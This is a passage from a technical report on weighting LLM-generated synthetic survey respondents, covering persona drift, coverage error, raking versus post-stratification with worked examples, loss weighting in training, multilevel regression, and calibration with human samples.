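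Song and Hong argue in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) that matching sex, age and region doesn't make a synthetic population representative, just as it doesn't make a quota sample representative. Simulation makes quotas easy to fill, because a program can produce 15 women in their thirties in a second without any refusals. The characteristics that the quotas don't control then depend on how the program fills in each profile.

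### Profiles written by a model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a language model fills in those details. For each US state they drew 1,000 combinations of age, sex, race and state from census data that preserve the joint distribution. They then compared four kinds of profile:

- The *meta* profile has only these four facts.
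- In the *objective* profile, a model adds measurable facts such as income, education, occupation and health insurance, mostly from fixed lists.
- The *subjective* profile adds personality scores, quirks, religion, ideology and party.
- For the *descriptive* profile, the model writes a free-form biography from the four original facts.

Six open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Athene, Nemotron, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) wrote about a million profiles in total. Each model then answered questions using its own profiles and those the others wrote. The questions covered the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and 20 choices that the team devised. Another 500 came from OpinionQA, a collection of real US survey results.

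The result was clearest when the larger Llama model both wrote the profiles and simulated the votes for the 2024 election. The meta profiles came closest to the real result. The simulated vote moved to the left as the model supplied more of the profile, and with the descriptive profiles the Democrat, Kamala Harris, won every state, including the 31 that Donald Trump actually won. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, although the models' training data probably included those results. The drift also appeared when one model answered from another's profiles, so it was not only due to a model responding to its own writing.

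Answers to the team's other questions shifted in the same direction. With more model-written detail, simulated respondents became more likely to choose a cleaner car at $35,000 over a dirtier one at $25,000, to value the liberal arts over science and engineering, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the shift cannot be shown to be an error. On OpinionQA, which does have human answers, how closely the simulated answers matched them also varied with the kind of profile, more on some topics than on others.

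The biographies were more positive than the other profiles. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and showed few signs of hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that these cheerful, emotional characters produced the skewed answers, which seems likely. The subjective profiles can also skew the vote more directly, because the model chooses each person's party. If it makes too many people Democrats, the simulated vote will lean too Democratic even if the model then simulates each voter perfectly.

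Weighting by age, sex, race and state would not have corrected the simulated vote. All four kinds of profile began with the same demographics, so the simulated electorate had the right number of white men over 60 in Texas, for example, but those simulated men were not representative of the real group. Quota sampling can fail in the same way even when every quota is filled.

The experiment's weakness is that each step added both more detail and more of the model's own writing. A better comparison would include equally detailed profiles taken from real people, which is feasible because the American Community Survey asks about nearly everything in the objective profile. A developer who needs income, occupation and health insurance can copy all three from one person's row and has little reason to let a model invent them. The six models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the drift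 may differ in current ones. The direction can differ too, since Li and colleagues found one model, Yi-34B, that leaned right when it simulated the 2020 election.

Ye and colleagues propose a more disciplined way to add detail. They used GPT-5.2 to extract relationships between personal characteristics from 11,638 studies of human behavior. For a given question, their software selects the traits that the research links to the answer, such as analytical thinking for belief in false news. It samples demographics from real records, then samples the traits using statistical relationships instead of asking a model to write a biography. In tests with three recent models, the method worked well for belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but had mixed results for attitudes to income redistribution, the most relevant of the three to political values. Most abstracts give the direction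 of a relationship but not its strength, so the method still depends on a language model's guesses.

*Persona Generators* (Cunningham, 2026) instead describes software that produces profiles covering the full range of human traits and opinions, including rare ones, whatever their share of the population. These profiles are useful for finding people whom a product serves badly. But if every profile counted equally, a view held by one person in a thousand could get as much weight as a common one. Before using the profiles to set a model's values, a developer would have to weight them by their real shares of the population, which are often unknown for opinions and personality traits.

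### People missing from the frame

All these methods can omit part of the constituency, a problem that statisticians call *coverage error*. Suppose the frame misses a fraction $m$ of the constituency. If the vote share is $p_{\text{in}}$ among the people it covers and $p_{\text{out}}$ among the rest, the error in the total is

$$p_{\text{in}} - p = m\,(p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}})$$

Leaving out a group causes little error in the total if the group is tiny or its members think like everyone else.

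Minors are usually the largest missing group. NVIDIA's US set contains only adults, and Song and Hong report that its Korean set covers ages 19 to 99. South Koreans can vote at 18, so the Korean set leaves out 18-year-old voters as well as all children. Excluding young children is reasonable because they couldn't answer most of the questions, but a 16-year-old who uses a chatbot every day could answer them.

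The American Community Survey includes non-citizens, who are roughly 8 percent of adults in the United States, but the American National Election Studies interviews only citizens. If non-citizens' vote share on an immigration question differs from that of citizens by 25 points, leaving them out moves the total by 2 points. In South Korea, whether the profiles cover foreign residents depends on which official statistics are used. The resident register excludes them and includes citizens who live abroad, while the census can include the 1.9 million adult foreigners in the country, about 4 percent of adults. NVIDIA doesn't disclose which definition its Korean set follows.

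Even a good frame can miss people whom the census missed. The Census Bureau's check of the 2020 census found a net undercount of about 5 percent for Hispanic residents. Weighting a sample to match official population totals can reproduce such errors.

People in institutions can be lost even when the sampling frame includes them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey Accuracy of the Data (2023)* lists prisons and nursing homes among the places the survey covers, so their residents are in the frame. But the seven census characteristics that Mazeika and colleagues put in each profile don't include whether someone lives in an institution or is a citizen. A prisoner in Ohio would look like any other Ohioan without a job, and a Mexican citizen in Texas would be labeled a Democrat or a Republican. Household income is also blank for people in group quarters, because they have no household,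 so a program that discards incomplete rows would remove all of them.

Homeless people are the hardest to include. The American Community Survey reaches people in shelters but not those who sleep outdoors, and a survey that samples home addresses misses nearly all of both groups. The federal count in January 2023 found about 257,000 people sleeping outdoors, less than 0.1 percent of the population. Even if they all disagreed with everyone else, leaving them out would barely change a national vote share. Their absence would matter much more on a question such as whether cities may clear homeless camps if votes were weighted by each person's stake in the outcome, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose. Reweighting the existing records couldn't recover their answers, so a developer would have to send interviewers to the camps.

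## How do post-stratification and raking work on simulated respondents?

Weights can correct a group's share when the profiles include too many or too few of its members, but they can't add people who are missing from the sampling frame. Statisticians mostly use post-stratification or raking, and choose between them largely by how detailed the official population figures are.

*Post-stratification* weights each cell so that its share of the sample equals its share of the population. If cell $j$ has a share $P_j$ of the population and $S_j$ of the sample, everyone in the cell gets the weight

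$$w_j = \frac{P_j}{S_j}$$

For example, if women are half of the population but 40 percent of the sample, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's counts 0.83 times.

This method needs the population share of every cell. To weight by age, sex and region together, a developer must know, for example, how many women in their thirties live in each region, and some governments publish only the separate totals. *Raking* needs only those totals. The developer scales the weights so that the age groups have the right shares, then scales them again so that the regions do. The second step slightly changes the age shares, so the developer repeats the cycle until all the shares match the population. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) note in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* that many public pollsters use raking as their standard method.

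### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 simulated respondents, of whom 50 are young and 60 live in cities. The population is 40 percent young and 50 percent urban, so both groups are overrepresented in the sample. The table shows the weighted number of people in each cell as raking proceeds.

| | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
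| After matching age | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| After matching place | 28.6 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 40.9 |
| After matching age again | 30.3 | 9.7 | 20.6 | 39.4 |
| After matching place again | 29.8 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 40.2 |
| Limit | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The developer first multiplies the weights of the 50 young respondents by 0.8, so that they count as the required 40, and the weights of the old respondents by 1.2. The urban respondents now count as 56 instead of the required 50, so the developer multiplies their weights by 50/56 and the rural weights by 50/44. After two full rounds, every cell is within a quarter of a person of its final value. With more rounds, the weights approach 30/40, or 0.75, for young urban respondents, 1 for young rural and old urban respondents, and about 1.33 for old rural respondents.

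Many other sets of weights would match both margins. Raking finds the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Each weight is the product of a factor for age and a factor for place. Here an old respondent counts 4/3 as much as a young one from the same kind of place, and a rural respondent counts 4/3 as much as an urban one of the same age.

Because of this structure, raking preserves the association between the two variables. In the sample, the odds that a young person lives in a city are 4 to 1, and for an old person they are 2 to 3, so the odds ratio is 6. After raking, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 2, and the ratio is still 6. Raking therefore corrects how many young people and city dwellers there are, but keeps any error in the sample's association between age and city living.

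Suppose a census table gives the true shares of the four cells as 25, 15, 25 and 35 percent. The margins are the same as before, but the odds ratio is only about 2.3, so the sample exaggerated how strongly young people cluster in cities. The developer can use this table to post-stratify.

| | Share preferring $x$ to $y$ | Unweighted | Raked | Post-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
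| Young rural | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Old urban | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Old rural | 0.6 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| **Vote share for $x$** | | **0.42** | **0.46** | **0.48** |

Raking removes two thirds of the error. The remaining 2 points come from the sample's exaggerated association, and the interaction formula from the retirement example gives the same figure. Raking overstates the young urban cell by 0.05, and the interaction is $0.2 - 0.8 - 0.4 + 0.6 = -0.4$, so the estimated vote share is too low by $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$. If age changed preferences by the same amount in the city and in the country, raking and post-stratification would give the same estimate.

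The total variation distance, used earlier to compare samples with the world's population, also works here. For true shares $P_c$ and weighted shares $Q_c$, it is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |Q_c - P_c|$$

In the example, the distance is 0.15 before weighting, 0.10 after raking and zero after post-stratification. It equals the largest error in the share of any group made up of whole cells. After raking, for instance, young urban and old rural people together have 70 percent of the weight instead of 60. If the respondents in each cell answer as real people would, the distance also limits the error in any vote share. The actual error is 6 points before weighting, where the limit is 15, and 2 points after raking, where the limit is 10.

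Weighting also costs some precision, because a total that depends heavily on a few people is less stable. The usual formula for the effective sample size, which measures this loss, comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The raked weights give an effective sample size of $100^2/105.8$, or about 94.5. The post-stratified weights vary more and give 90.7, a reasonable reduction in exchange for removing the last 2 points of error.

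### Empty cells and extreme weights

If the sample contained no young rural people, post-stratification would fail visibly because the formula would divide by zero. Raking would still produce weights. It works by multiplication, so an empty group stays at zero, and the only way to match both margins is to give young urban people 40 percent of the total weight, old urban people 10 percent and old rural people 50 percent. Both margins would match, but young rural people would have no votes and the vote share would be 0.42, as far off as with no weights.

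Empty cells are hard to avoid with many variables. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) describes a New York survey whose eight weighting variables, such as age, education, poverty and family size, form 48,000 cells. The survey had 2,002 respondents, so at least 95 percent of the cells were empty. Analysts usually respond by merging cells, or by raking to the margins and to a few important pairs of variables. These choices depend on judgment, so two competent analysts can produce different weights for the same survey. Si and colleagues prefer a multilevel model, which pools information across similar cells.

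A nearly empty cell can produce an extreme weight. Suppose one respondent out of 100 represents a fifth of the population and so gets a weight of 20. A change in that person's answer would move the vote share by 20 points, and the effective sample size falls to about 22. Analysts often *trim* such weights, for example by capping this one at 5 and spreading the excess over the other 99 people. The effective sample size rises to 86, but the group now has 5 percent of the weight instead of 20. If 90 percent of the group and half of everyone else prefer $x$, trimming lowers the expected vote share from 58 to 52 percent, a bias that is sometimes worth accepting for a less noisy estimate.

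Trimming weights after raking also disturbs the margins that raking had matched. Barratt and colleagues instead include the weight limits in the original calculation. For example, their method can look for the most even weights that stay between half and twice the average while keeping the share of women between 49 and 51 percent. The analyst can thus decide in advance how much mismatch is acceptable.

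Researchers tested weighting on a US health survey with 437,436 responses. They drew a skewed sample of 10,000 people, 41 percent of them women compared with 55 percent in the full survey, and weighted it to match the survey on state, age, sex, education, income and general health. The weights also corrected the distribution of height, which the researchers hadn't used in the weighting. The largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution of height and the full survey's fell from 7.8 to 0.8 percentage points. The test favored weighting, because the researchers had created the skew with the same characteristics they then corrected for, and height depends heavily on sex. Weighting may work less well for political opinions, which may depend on things that no census records.

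### What changes when nobody can refuse

In a survey of real people, weights partly make up for those who can't be reached or won't take part. The analyst assumes that within a cell, the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. Simulated respondents have no nonresponse to correct, so the weights correct only the set of profiles, which may be unbalanced because the developer ignored the weights in a census file, used an old census or drew too few rows. The developer needs a different and stronger assumption, that the model's answers for a cell match those of the real people in it.

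For simulated respondents, the nearest equivalent of a refusal is an answer that a program can't use. Doudkin (2026) tested simulated panels in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* and asked again up to twice when a model's output was invalid. Over 99 percent of the collected answers were valid. A developer should still compute the weights after discarding unusable answers, in case the failures are concentrated in a few cells.

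Simulation also makes cells as easy to fill as quotas, because a developer can draw more records from the census file. Sana and colleagues worked with real raters, and the largest panel that could meet their quotas had only 145 of the 1,394 raters. A developer with a large frame can draw profiles in the right proportions, or can put the same number in every cell, so that small groups are estimated as carefully as large ones, and then post-stratify.

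A lower effective sample size is therefore a minor problem in a simulation. In the worked example, 106 simulated respondents would restore the precision of 100. But Kish's formula accounts only for the weights and assumes that the respondents are otherwise independent. Doudkin built panels of 500 respondents, each defined by four characteristics. The panels contained only 57 to 120 distinct profiles, and a model's answers hardly varied when a profile recurred. Treating each distinct profile as the unit made the margins of error about 2.3 times as wide, as if the panels had roughly 100 respondents. Adding more copies of the same profiles would not improve the precision.

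Doudkin's panels also show that a sample can be unrepresentative even when the full file is accurate. The full files matched the population margins to within 0.1 percentage points, but the panels were the first 500 rows, and some of their shares were off by as much as 5.4 points. Doudkin built another panel that followed the mix of profiles in the full US file and repeated one comparison. Asking for the probability of each answer, rather than asking respondents to tick the answers that applied, reduced the average error by 7.26 points in the original panel and 7.43 points in the new one, so the imbalance had hardly affected this comparison. In the study's main comparison, panels that ticked answers missed real survey results by about 12 points on average, far more than an imbalance of this size would normally cause.

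### A million Korean profiles

Both methods need a population to match, and official statistics offer several. Song and Hong examined how much the choice matters for NVIDIA's Korean persona set. They sorted its 1,000,000 profiles into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and measured the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and different official figures for people aged 19 and over.

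| Official figures | Who is included | Distance | After raking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | Citizens, including those abroad | 0.0181 | 0.0073 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | Citizens, including those abroad | 0.0075 | 0.0068 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | Citizens, including those abroad | 0.0083 | 0.0070 |
| Census of nationals, November 2024 | Citizens living in Korea | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |

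The first row uses the latest register figures available when NVIDIA released the profiles. A distance of 0.0181 means that no group made up of these cells is off by more than 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a random survey of 2,900 people. For comparison, drawing sex, age and province independently from their correct margins would give a distance of 0.0520, and drawing a million people at random from the true population would give about 0.0051. NVIDIA's profiles therefore capture most of the association between the three variables, but chance alone can't explain the remaining distance from the April 2026 register.

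The date of the register explains much of the gap. Song and Hong compared the same profiles with the register in 19 months, and the distance ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222. The country grew older over that time. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17 percent of NVIDIA's profiles. They were 15.20 percent of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.30 percent by April 2026. Someone who checked only the later month might conclude that NVIDIA's software generates too few older people, especially in Seoul and the surrounding province, where the gaps were largest. Over those 15 months the register's distribution moved by 0.0160, more than twice the distance between the profiles and the January figures.

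The definition of the population matters about as much. The distance from the 2024 census of nationals is 0.0056, within the range that a random draw of a million people would produce. It rises to 0.0142 when the census figures also include foreign residents. The two versions of the census differ by 0.0131. NVIDIA may have started from figures resembling the census of nationals, but Song and Hong say they can't identify the source NVIDIA used.

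The order of the candidates can also change. With the 2025 census, released in July 2026, the distance from nationals grew to 0.0139, and the October 2025 register became the closer match, at 0.0125. Saying that a persona set "matches the Korean population" therefore means little without the date and the definition of that population.

The developer should choose the reference that matches the constituency, even if another gives a smaller distance. If everyone who lives in Korea has standing, the developer should weight to the full census, although the profiles match it less closely. If only voters have standing, the register is more suitable, but the developer also needs 18-year-olds, whom NVIDIA's set leaves out. The reference date should be as close as possible to the time of training.

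The adjustment is easy at this level of detail. Raking to the April 2026 register required weights between 0.913 and 1.093, while post-stratification required weights between 0.874 and 1.235 and brought the distance to zero. Both stay well inside the range of 0.7 to 1.5 that Korean rules allow for election polls, and both reduce the effective sample size by only about 0.2 percent. The smallest cell had 246 profiles, but finer divisions can leave cells empty even with a million profiles. With five-year age groups, one of 544 cells is empty, and with single years of age, 25 of 2,754 are.

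All this applies to the full file, but a developer may use only a small part of it. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 500 profiles drawn at random would differ from the population by a distance of roughly 0.2 across the 204 cells, ten times the largest figure in the table. These errors mostly average out over the questions if each question goes to a new random panel, but they persist if the same 500 profiles answer everything. In that case, weighting the panel matters much more than making fine adjustments to the file.

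A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small error in the vote. A bias limit of 1.81 points applies only if the answers within each cell are correct, and Jang and colleagues found errors of about 30 points with census-based Korean profiles. Human polls have a milder form of this problem. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic bias.

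### Carrying the weights into training

Once the weights exist, a developer can apply them in at least four ways:

- *Weighted drawing*, described earlier for census files, builds the weights into the choice of profiles.
- *Weighted votes* come from asking everyone and computing a weighted vote share, which becomes the training target.
- *Loss weights* keep the individual answers as training examples and multiply the penalty for each one by the respondent's weight.
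- *Replication* copies the answers of underrepresented respondents until the groups have the right proportions.

For the kind of training that Mazeika and colleagues used, all four have the same objective on average, apart from rounding in the number of copies. Let $v_i$ be 1 if respondent $i$ chose A and 0 otherwise, and let the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the individual penalties is then

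$$-\sum_i w_i\left[v_i\log P(A) + (1-v_i)\log P(B)\right] = -\,p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $p = \sum_i w_i v_i$ is the weighted vote share. With the raked weights in the worked example, each method pulls the model towards choosing $x$ 46 percent of the time. The methods differ in noise, in cost and in how easily the developer can revise the weights later.

Weighted drawing suits a simulated assembly that uses new respondents for each question, because no vote gets an extreme weight. Weighted votes work better for a small panel that has already answered, since redrawing from it produces duplicates that add noise and no information. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) computed its answer distributions with weighted votes, using the weights of real survey respondents. This method also lets the developer keep the raw votes and recalculate the shares for a new census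 or a different proposed constituency without asking new questions.

Loss weights can make training erratic. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared them with resampling, which draws training examples in the correct proportions. A network learns in small steps, each based on a few examples, and a rare example with a large weight causes an occasional huge step. Suppose group $j$ has a share $a_j$ of the population and $f_j$ of the data, and the groups call for steps of similar size before weighting. The average squared step with loss weights is then larger than with resampling by a factor of

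$$\sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{f_j}$$

Kish's design effect is the sample size divided by the effective sample size. In the worked example it is 1.06, which hardly matters. It is 3.8 in one of An and colleagues' examples, where a group with 60 percent of the population supplied only 10 percent of the data. In that example, training with loss weights drifted away from the best solution even when it started nearby, while training with resampling stayed close.

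They found a similar difference on real data. In a bank's marketing records, almost eight customers turned down an offer for every one who accepted, and the team wanted the two groups to count equally. A small network scored 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.952 with resampling, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These networks were far smaller than a language model, and few synthetic populations need such severe corrections.

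A more basic problem is that loss weights can lose their effect as training continues. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network to recognize four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With loss weights, the network learned all four at a similar pace. Without them, it learned the rare digits much later. But in the simplified model the paper uses to explain this result, the weights made no difference by the end of training. A network with enough capacity can fit every example, and once every penalty is near zero, multiplying some of them by 5 still leaves them near zero.

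This problem shouldn't affect a simulated assembly much. Respondents give conflicting answers to the same question, and the trained model doesn't see who gave which answer, so it can't fit them all, and the weights still determine the compromise. A dataset in which each person rates different conversations is more vulnerable, because a large model could in principle fit nearly every rating. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which loss weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

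Sana and colleagues trained on ratings of this kind, and their results don't fit the pattern neatly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version that weighted all the raters beat the unweighted version in 52.0 percent of comparisons, as judged by GPT-5.2. The version trained only on the panel of 145 beat the unweighted version in 61.8 percent, although weighting and panel selection have the same objective on average. The weighted version's small advantage also grew with model size, whereas the earlier work suggests it should shrink. The team drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. The panel's data were also a tenth as large, so the same number of training steps repeated them about 20 times instead of twice. The ranking stayed the same when the team shortened the panel model's training, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

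Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They imagined a population split evenly between people less likely to find a tweet offensive (type A) and people more likely to (type B). To generate judgments for 3,000 real tweets, they started from the proportion of human annotators who had called each tweet offensive, then lowered it for type A and raised it for type B by 5 to 30 percentage points.

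A balanced dataset had six judgments of each type per tweet, while an unbalanced one had six from type A and three from type B. Post-stratification gives each type A judgment a weight of 0.75 and each type B judgment a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each type B judgment once. The team then trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, on each dataset and measured the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. With the unbalanced data, the gap grew as the two types' judgments diverged. With the copies added, the gap stayed close to the one for the balanced data.

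The F1 score, a standard measure of yes-or-no accuracy, was almost the same across the datasets. A target utility depends on vote shares, so a developer who checked only whether the model agrees with the majority could miss a large demographic imbalance. On hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, PAIR did not clearly help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided the annotators about evenly. The test conditions also favored PAIR, because type A or B explained all the differences between groups and the weights used exactly that variable. Real annotators differ in ways that a developer may not have recorded.

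Replication needs whole numbers, so it handles small corrections poorly. The raked weights in the worked example, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1.33, all round to 1, so PAIR would change nothing. Multiplying them by 12 gives 9, 12, 12 and 16 copies, which is exact but turns 100 answers into 1,200. Copying also adds no information. In Eckman and colleagues' adjusted data, each tweet has 12 judgments but an effective sample size of 8. A developer can ask three more simulated people of type B instead of copying the first three, but the model may return near-copies if the new profiles are too similar to the old ones.

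## When does multilevel regression help?

A weight changes how much each answer counts, but it can't make an estimate reliable for a cell with only three or four answers, or provide one for a cell with none. *Multilevel regression and post-stratification* (MRP) fits a statistical model to the answers from all the cells and uses it to estimate the vote share in each one. It then averages these estimates, weighted by each cell's share of the population, as ordinary post-stratification does.

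Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, introduced the method and applied it to US pre-election polls. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, used it on national polls from the 1988 and 1992 campaigns, with 64 demographic groups in each of 50 states, or 3,200 cells. When they checked the estimates against state election results, the method did better than the models political scientists commonly used. They expected it to be most useful for estimating each state's opinions on issues, not for forecasting elections.

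### Many cells, few coefficients

The regression needs less data because it estimates an effect for each characteristic instead of a separate vote share for each cell. An example in Stan's *Poststratification*, part of the guide to a programming language for statistical models, has four age groups, two sexes, five income groups and 50 states. These form 2,000 cells but need only 61 coefficients. If $p_j$ is the vote share in cell $j$, the model is

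$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{age}(j)} + \gamma_{\text{sex}(j)} + \delta_{\text{income}(j)} + \epsilon_{\text{state}(j)}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every estimated share between 0 and 1. On the right, $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and each other term raises or lowers it for one characteristic.

The model is *multilevel* because it treats the 50 state effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If the states' answers differ little, the estimated spread is small and the model pulls each state's estimate strongly towards the average. The age and income effects have their own distributions. Sex has only two categories, too few to estimate a spread, so it gets an ordinary coefficient. The model can also include a fact about each state, such as its vote in the last election, which helps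 predict opinion in states with few respondents.

### Partial pooling in one cell

Suppose three of the four respondents in a cell prefer $x$ to $y$, while the average across all cells is an even split. *No pooling* estimates the cell by its own average, 0.75, while *complete pooling* gives every cell the overall average, 0.50. MRP uses *partial pooling*, which gives an estimate between the two.

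Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, gives the formula for a simple model that has cells but no other characteristics:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{n_j\,\bar y_j/\sigma_y^2 + \mu/\sigma_\theta^2}{n_j/\sigma_y^2 + 1/\sigma_\theta^2}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of respondents in the cell, $\bar y_j$ is their average and $\mu$ is the overall average. The variance of answers within a cell is $\sigma_y^2$, and the variance of the true vote shares between cells is $\sigma_\theta^2$. Let these be 0.25 and 0.01, so that a typical cell differs from the overall average by about 10 percentage points. The cell's own average then counts 4/0.25, or 16, and the overall average counts 1/0.01, or 100. The estimate is

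$$\frac{16 \times 0.75 + 100 \times 0.50}{116} \approx 0.53$$

The four answers move the estimate by only 3 points because four people could easily split three to one by chance. With 100 respondents and the same average, the estimate would be 0.70. If cells typically differed by 20 points instead of 10, the four answers would move the estimate to 0.60.

Partial pooling has much the same effect as trimming extreme weights. Gelman shows that it roughly amounts to pulling each post-stratification weight towards 1. In an earlier example, one of 100 respondents stood for a fifth of the population and so had a weight of 20. If the other 99 occupy many small cells, partial pooling with the variances above would reduce that weight to about 1.7. This removes most of the noise, but only by assuming that the poorly sampled fifth probably resembles everyone else.

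By the same formula, pooling does not change the total when the sample already contains the right share of every cell, because all the weights are 1 with or without pooling. MRP is therefore useful when a sample is unbalanced or when a developer wants estimates for particular groups.

### Assumptions and weak predictors

Like weighting, MRP assumes that the people who answered resemble the others in their cell. That is doubtful for social media, where posting about a candidate can depend directly on a person's politics. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had GPT-3.5 infer the demographics and voting preferences of real Twitter users from their posts and profiles, then estimated the 2020 presidential vote in each state. They added a correction to MRP for this kind of selection, and their estimates were about as accurate as those of the polling aggregator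 FiveThirtyEight. The language model only classified real people and didn't answer for them.

MRP also needs the population of every cell, so a developer who has only separate totals must first estimate the joint distribution. The estimates also depend on which terms the regression includes. In the earlier example of city and country, support for $x$ was 60 points higher in the country among young people but only 20 points higher among old people. A model with separate terms for age and place would give both age groups the same difference in log-odds between city and country, and so misestimate both. Adding a term for the combination of age and place would solve this, but each extra term needs more data.

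The quality of the predictors is a more serious problem. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, took 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans. For each question, they treated the respondents as the population and drew 200 samples of 1,500. Their model used age, education, gender and race, and each state's presidential vote and share of religious conservatives.

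The average correlation between estimated and true state opinions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, depending on the question, with a median of 0.56. Questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research averaged 0.81, while the others averaged 0.51. States differ more on these cultural questions, and religion and presidential vote predict the differences better. In a sample of 1,500, about half the states have fewer than 20 respondents, so the estimates depend heavily on the predictors. When Buttice and Highton generated artificial data, the correlation was 0.17 with weak state predictors and little difference between states, and 0.87 with strong predictors and large differences. Even so, MRP estimates were usually better than the raw state averages.

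The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, whose own tests had been more favorable to MRP, objected that the "true" opinions were themselves noisy, since even these large surveys contained very few people from the smallest states. Allowing for that noise improved MRP's measured performance by about a third. In an exchange on Gelman's blog, Buttice and Highton (2013) and Lax still agreed on the main practical point, that MRP's performance varies and a researcher with a single sample can't easily tell how good the estimates are.

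MRP is harder to use for a target utility because the utility covers many unrelated questions. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* notes that MRP needs a separate model for every outcome, whereas raking produces a single set of weights that can be used for all questions. The simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues would have needed 12,746 models, and a variable that predicts views on abortion may be useless for predicting a choice between a kayak and a horse. An earlier Pew comparison of other methods found that accuracy depended much more on the choice of variables than on the method, and that adding political variables worked better than using demographics alone.

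### When simulated answers are cheap

Partial pooling reduces noise but adds some bias, which is worthwhile when answers are scarce. Simulated answers are usually plentiful, though, and Si and colleagues note that the pull towards the average vanishes as a sample grows. If 400 simulated respondents in the example cell answered and 75 percent preferred $x$, partial pooling would give 0.74, compared with 0.75 without pooling.

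However, more simulated answers don't make the simulation more accurate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) treats a language model as a hidden pool of $\kappa$ people drawn from the real population. Each query samples one of them, so even unlimited queries would give only the pool's average. If $\kappa$ were 50 and the real population were evenly split, that average would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, however many queries the developer ran.

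Pooling still helps when the number of queries is limited. One answer from each of 2,000 cells on each of 12,746 pairs would take about 25 million queries, compared with the 76,476 votes that Mazeika and colleagues collected. Their random panels need no pooling to estimate a national total, apart from the party coin toss and any flaws in the draw. But recomputing the target for Texans alone, for example, would leave few votes or none on most pairs, so the regression would probably have to share information between similar questions as well as similar people.

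### Adding a small human sample

Human answers remain expensive, so pooling is most valuable for them, but they seem worth the cost. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared answers from six language models with the World Values Survey and found a statistically significant difference in 94.4 percent of 90 comparisons. In most cases, even small or demographically skewed human samples were closer to the survey than the models' answers were.

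A developer can also use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls statistical calibration. Suppose 62 percent of 10,000 simulated respondents prefer $x$. The developer also asks 200 real people and simulates the same 200. If 52 percent of the real people and 60 percent of their simulated counterparts prefer $x$, the simulation overstates support by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 54 percent.

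The correction adds noise because it comes from only 200 people. With these numbers, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human sample alone only if the simulation gets fewer than about a quarter of the individual answers wrong. A simulation that reproduces averages but can't predict which person gives which answer would make the corrected estimate less precise.

A developer should therefore assign more of the human respondents to questions where simulation is least informative. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but not who wants to ban gas stoves. The gas-stove question needs more human respondents, but a developer can't be sure which other questions are like it before collecting any human answers.

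### Ten methods on a Korean survey

In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) tested human and simulated data on the same task. Kim used an annual survey of Korean households that asks whether people use services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions, and divided the 8,675 usable respondents from 2024 into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. The main results cover six services.

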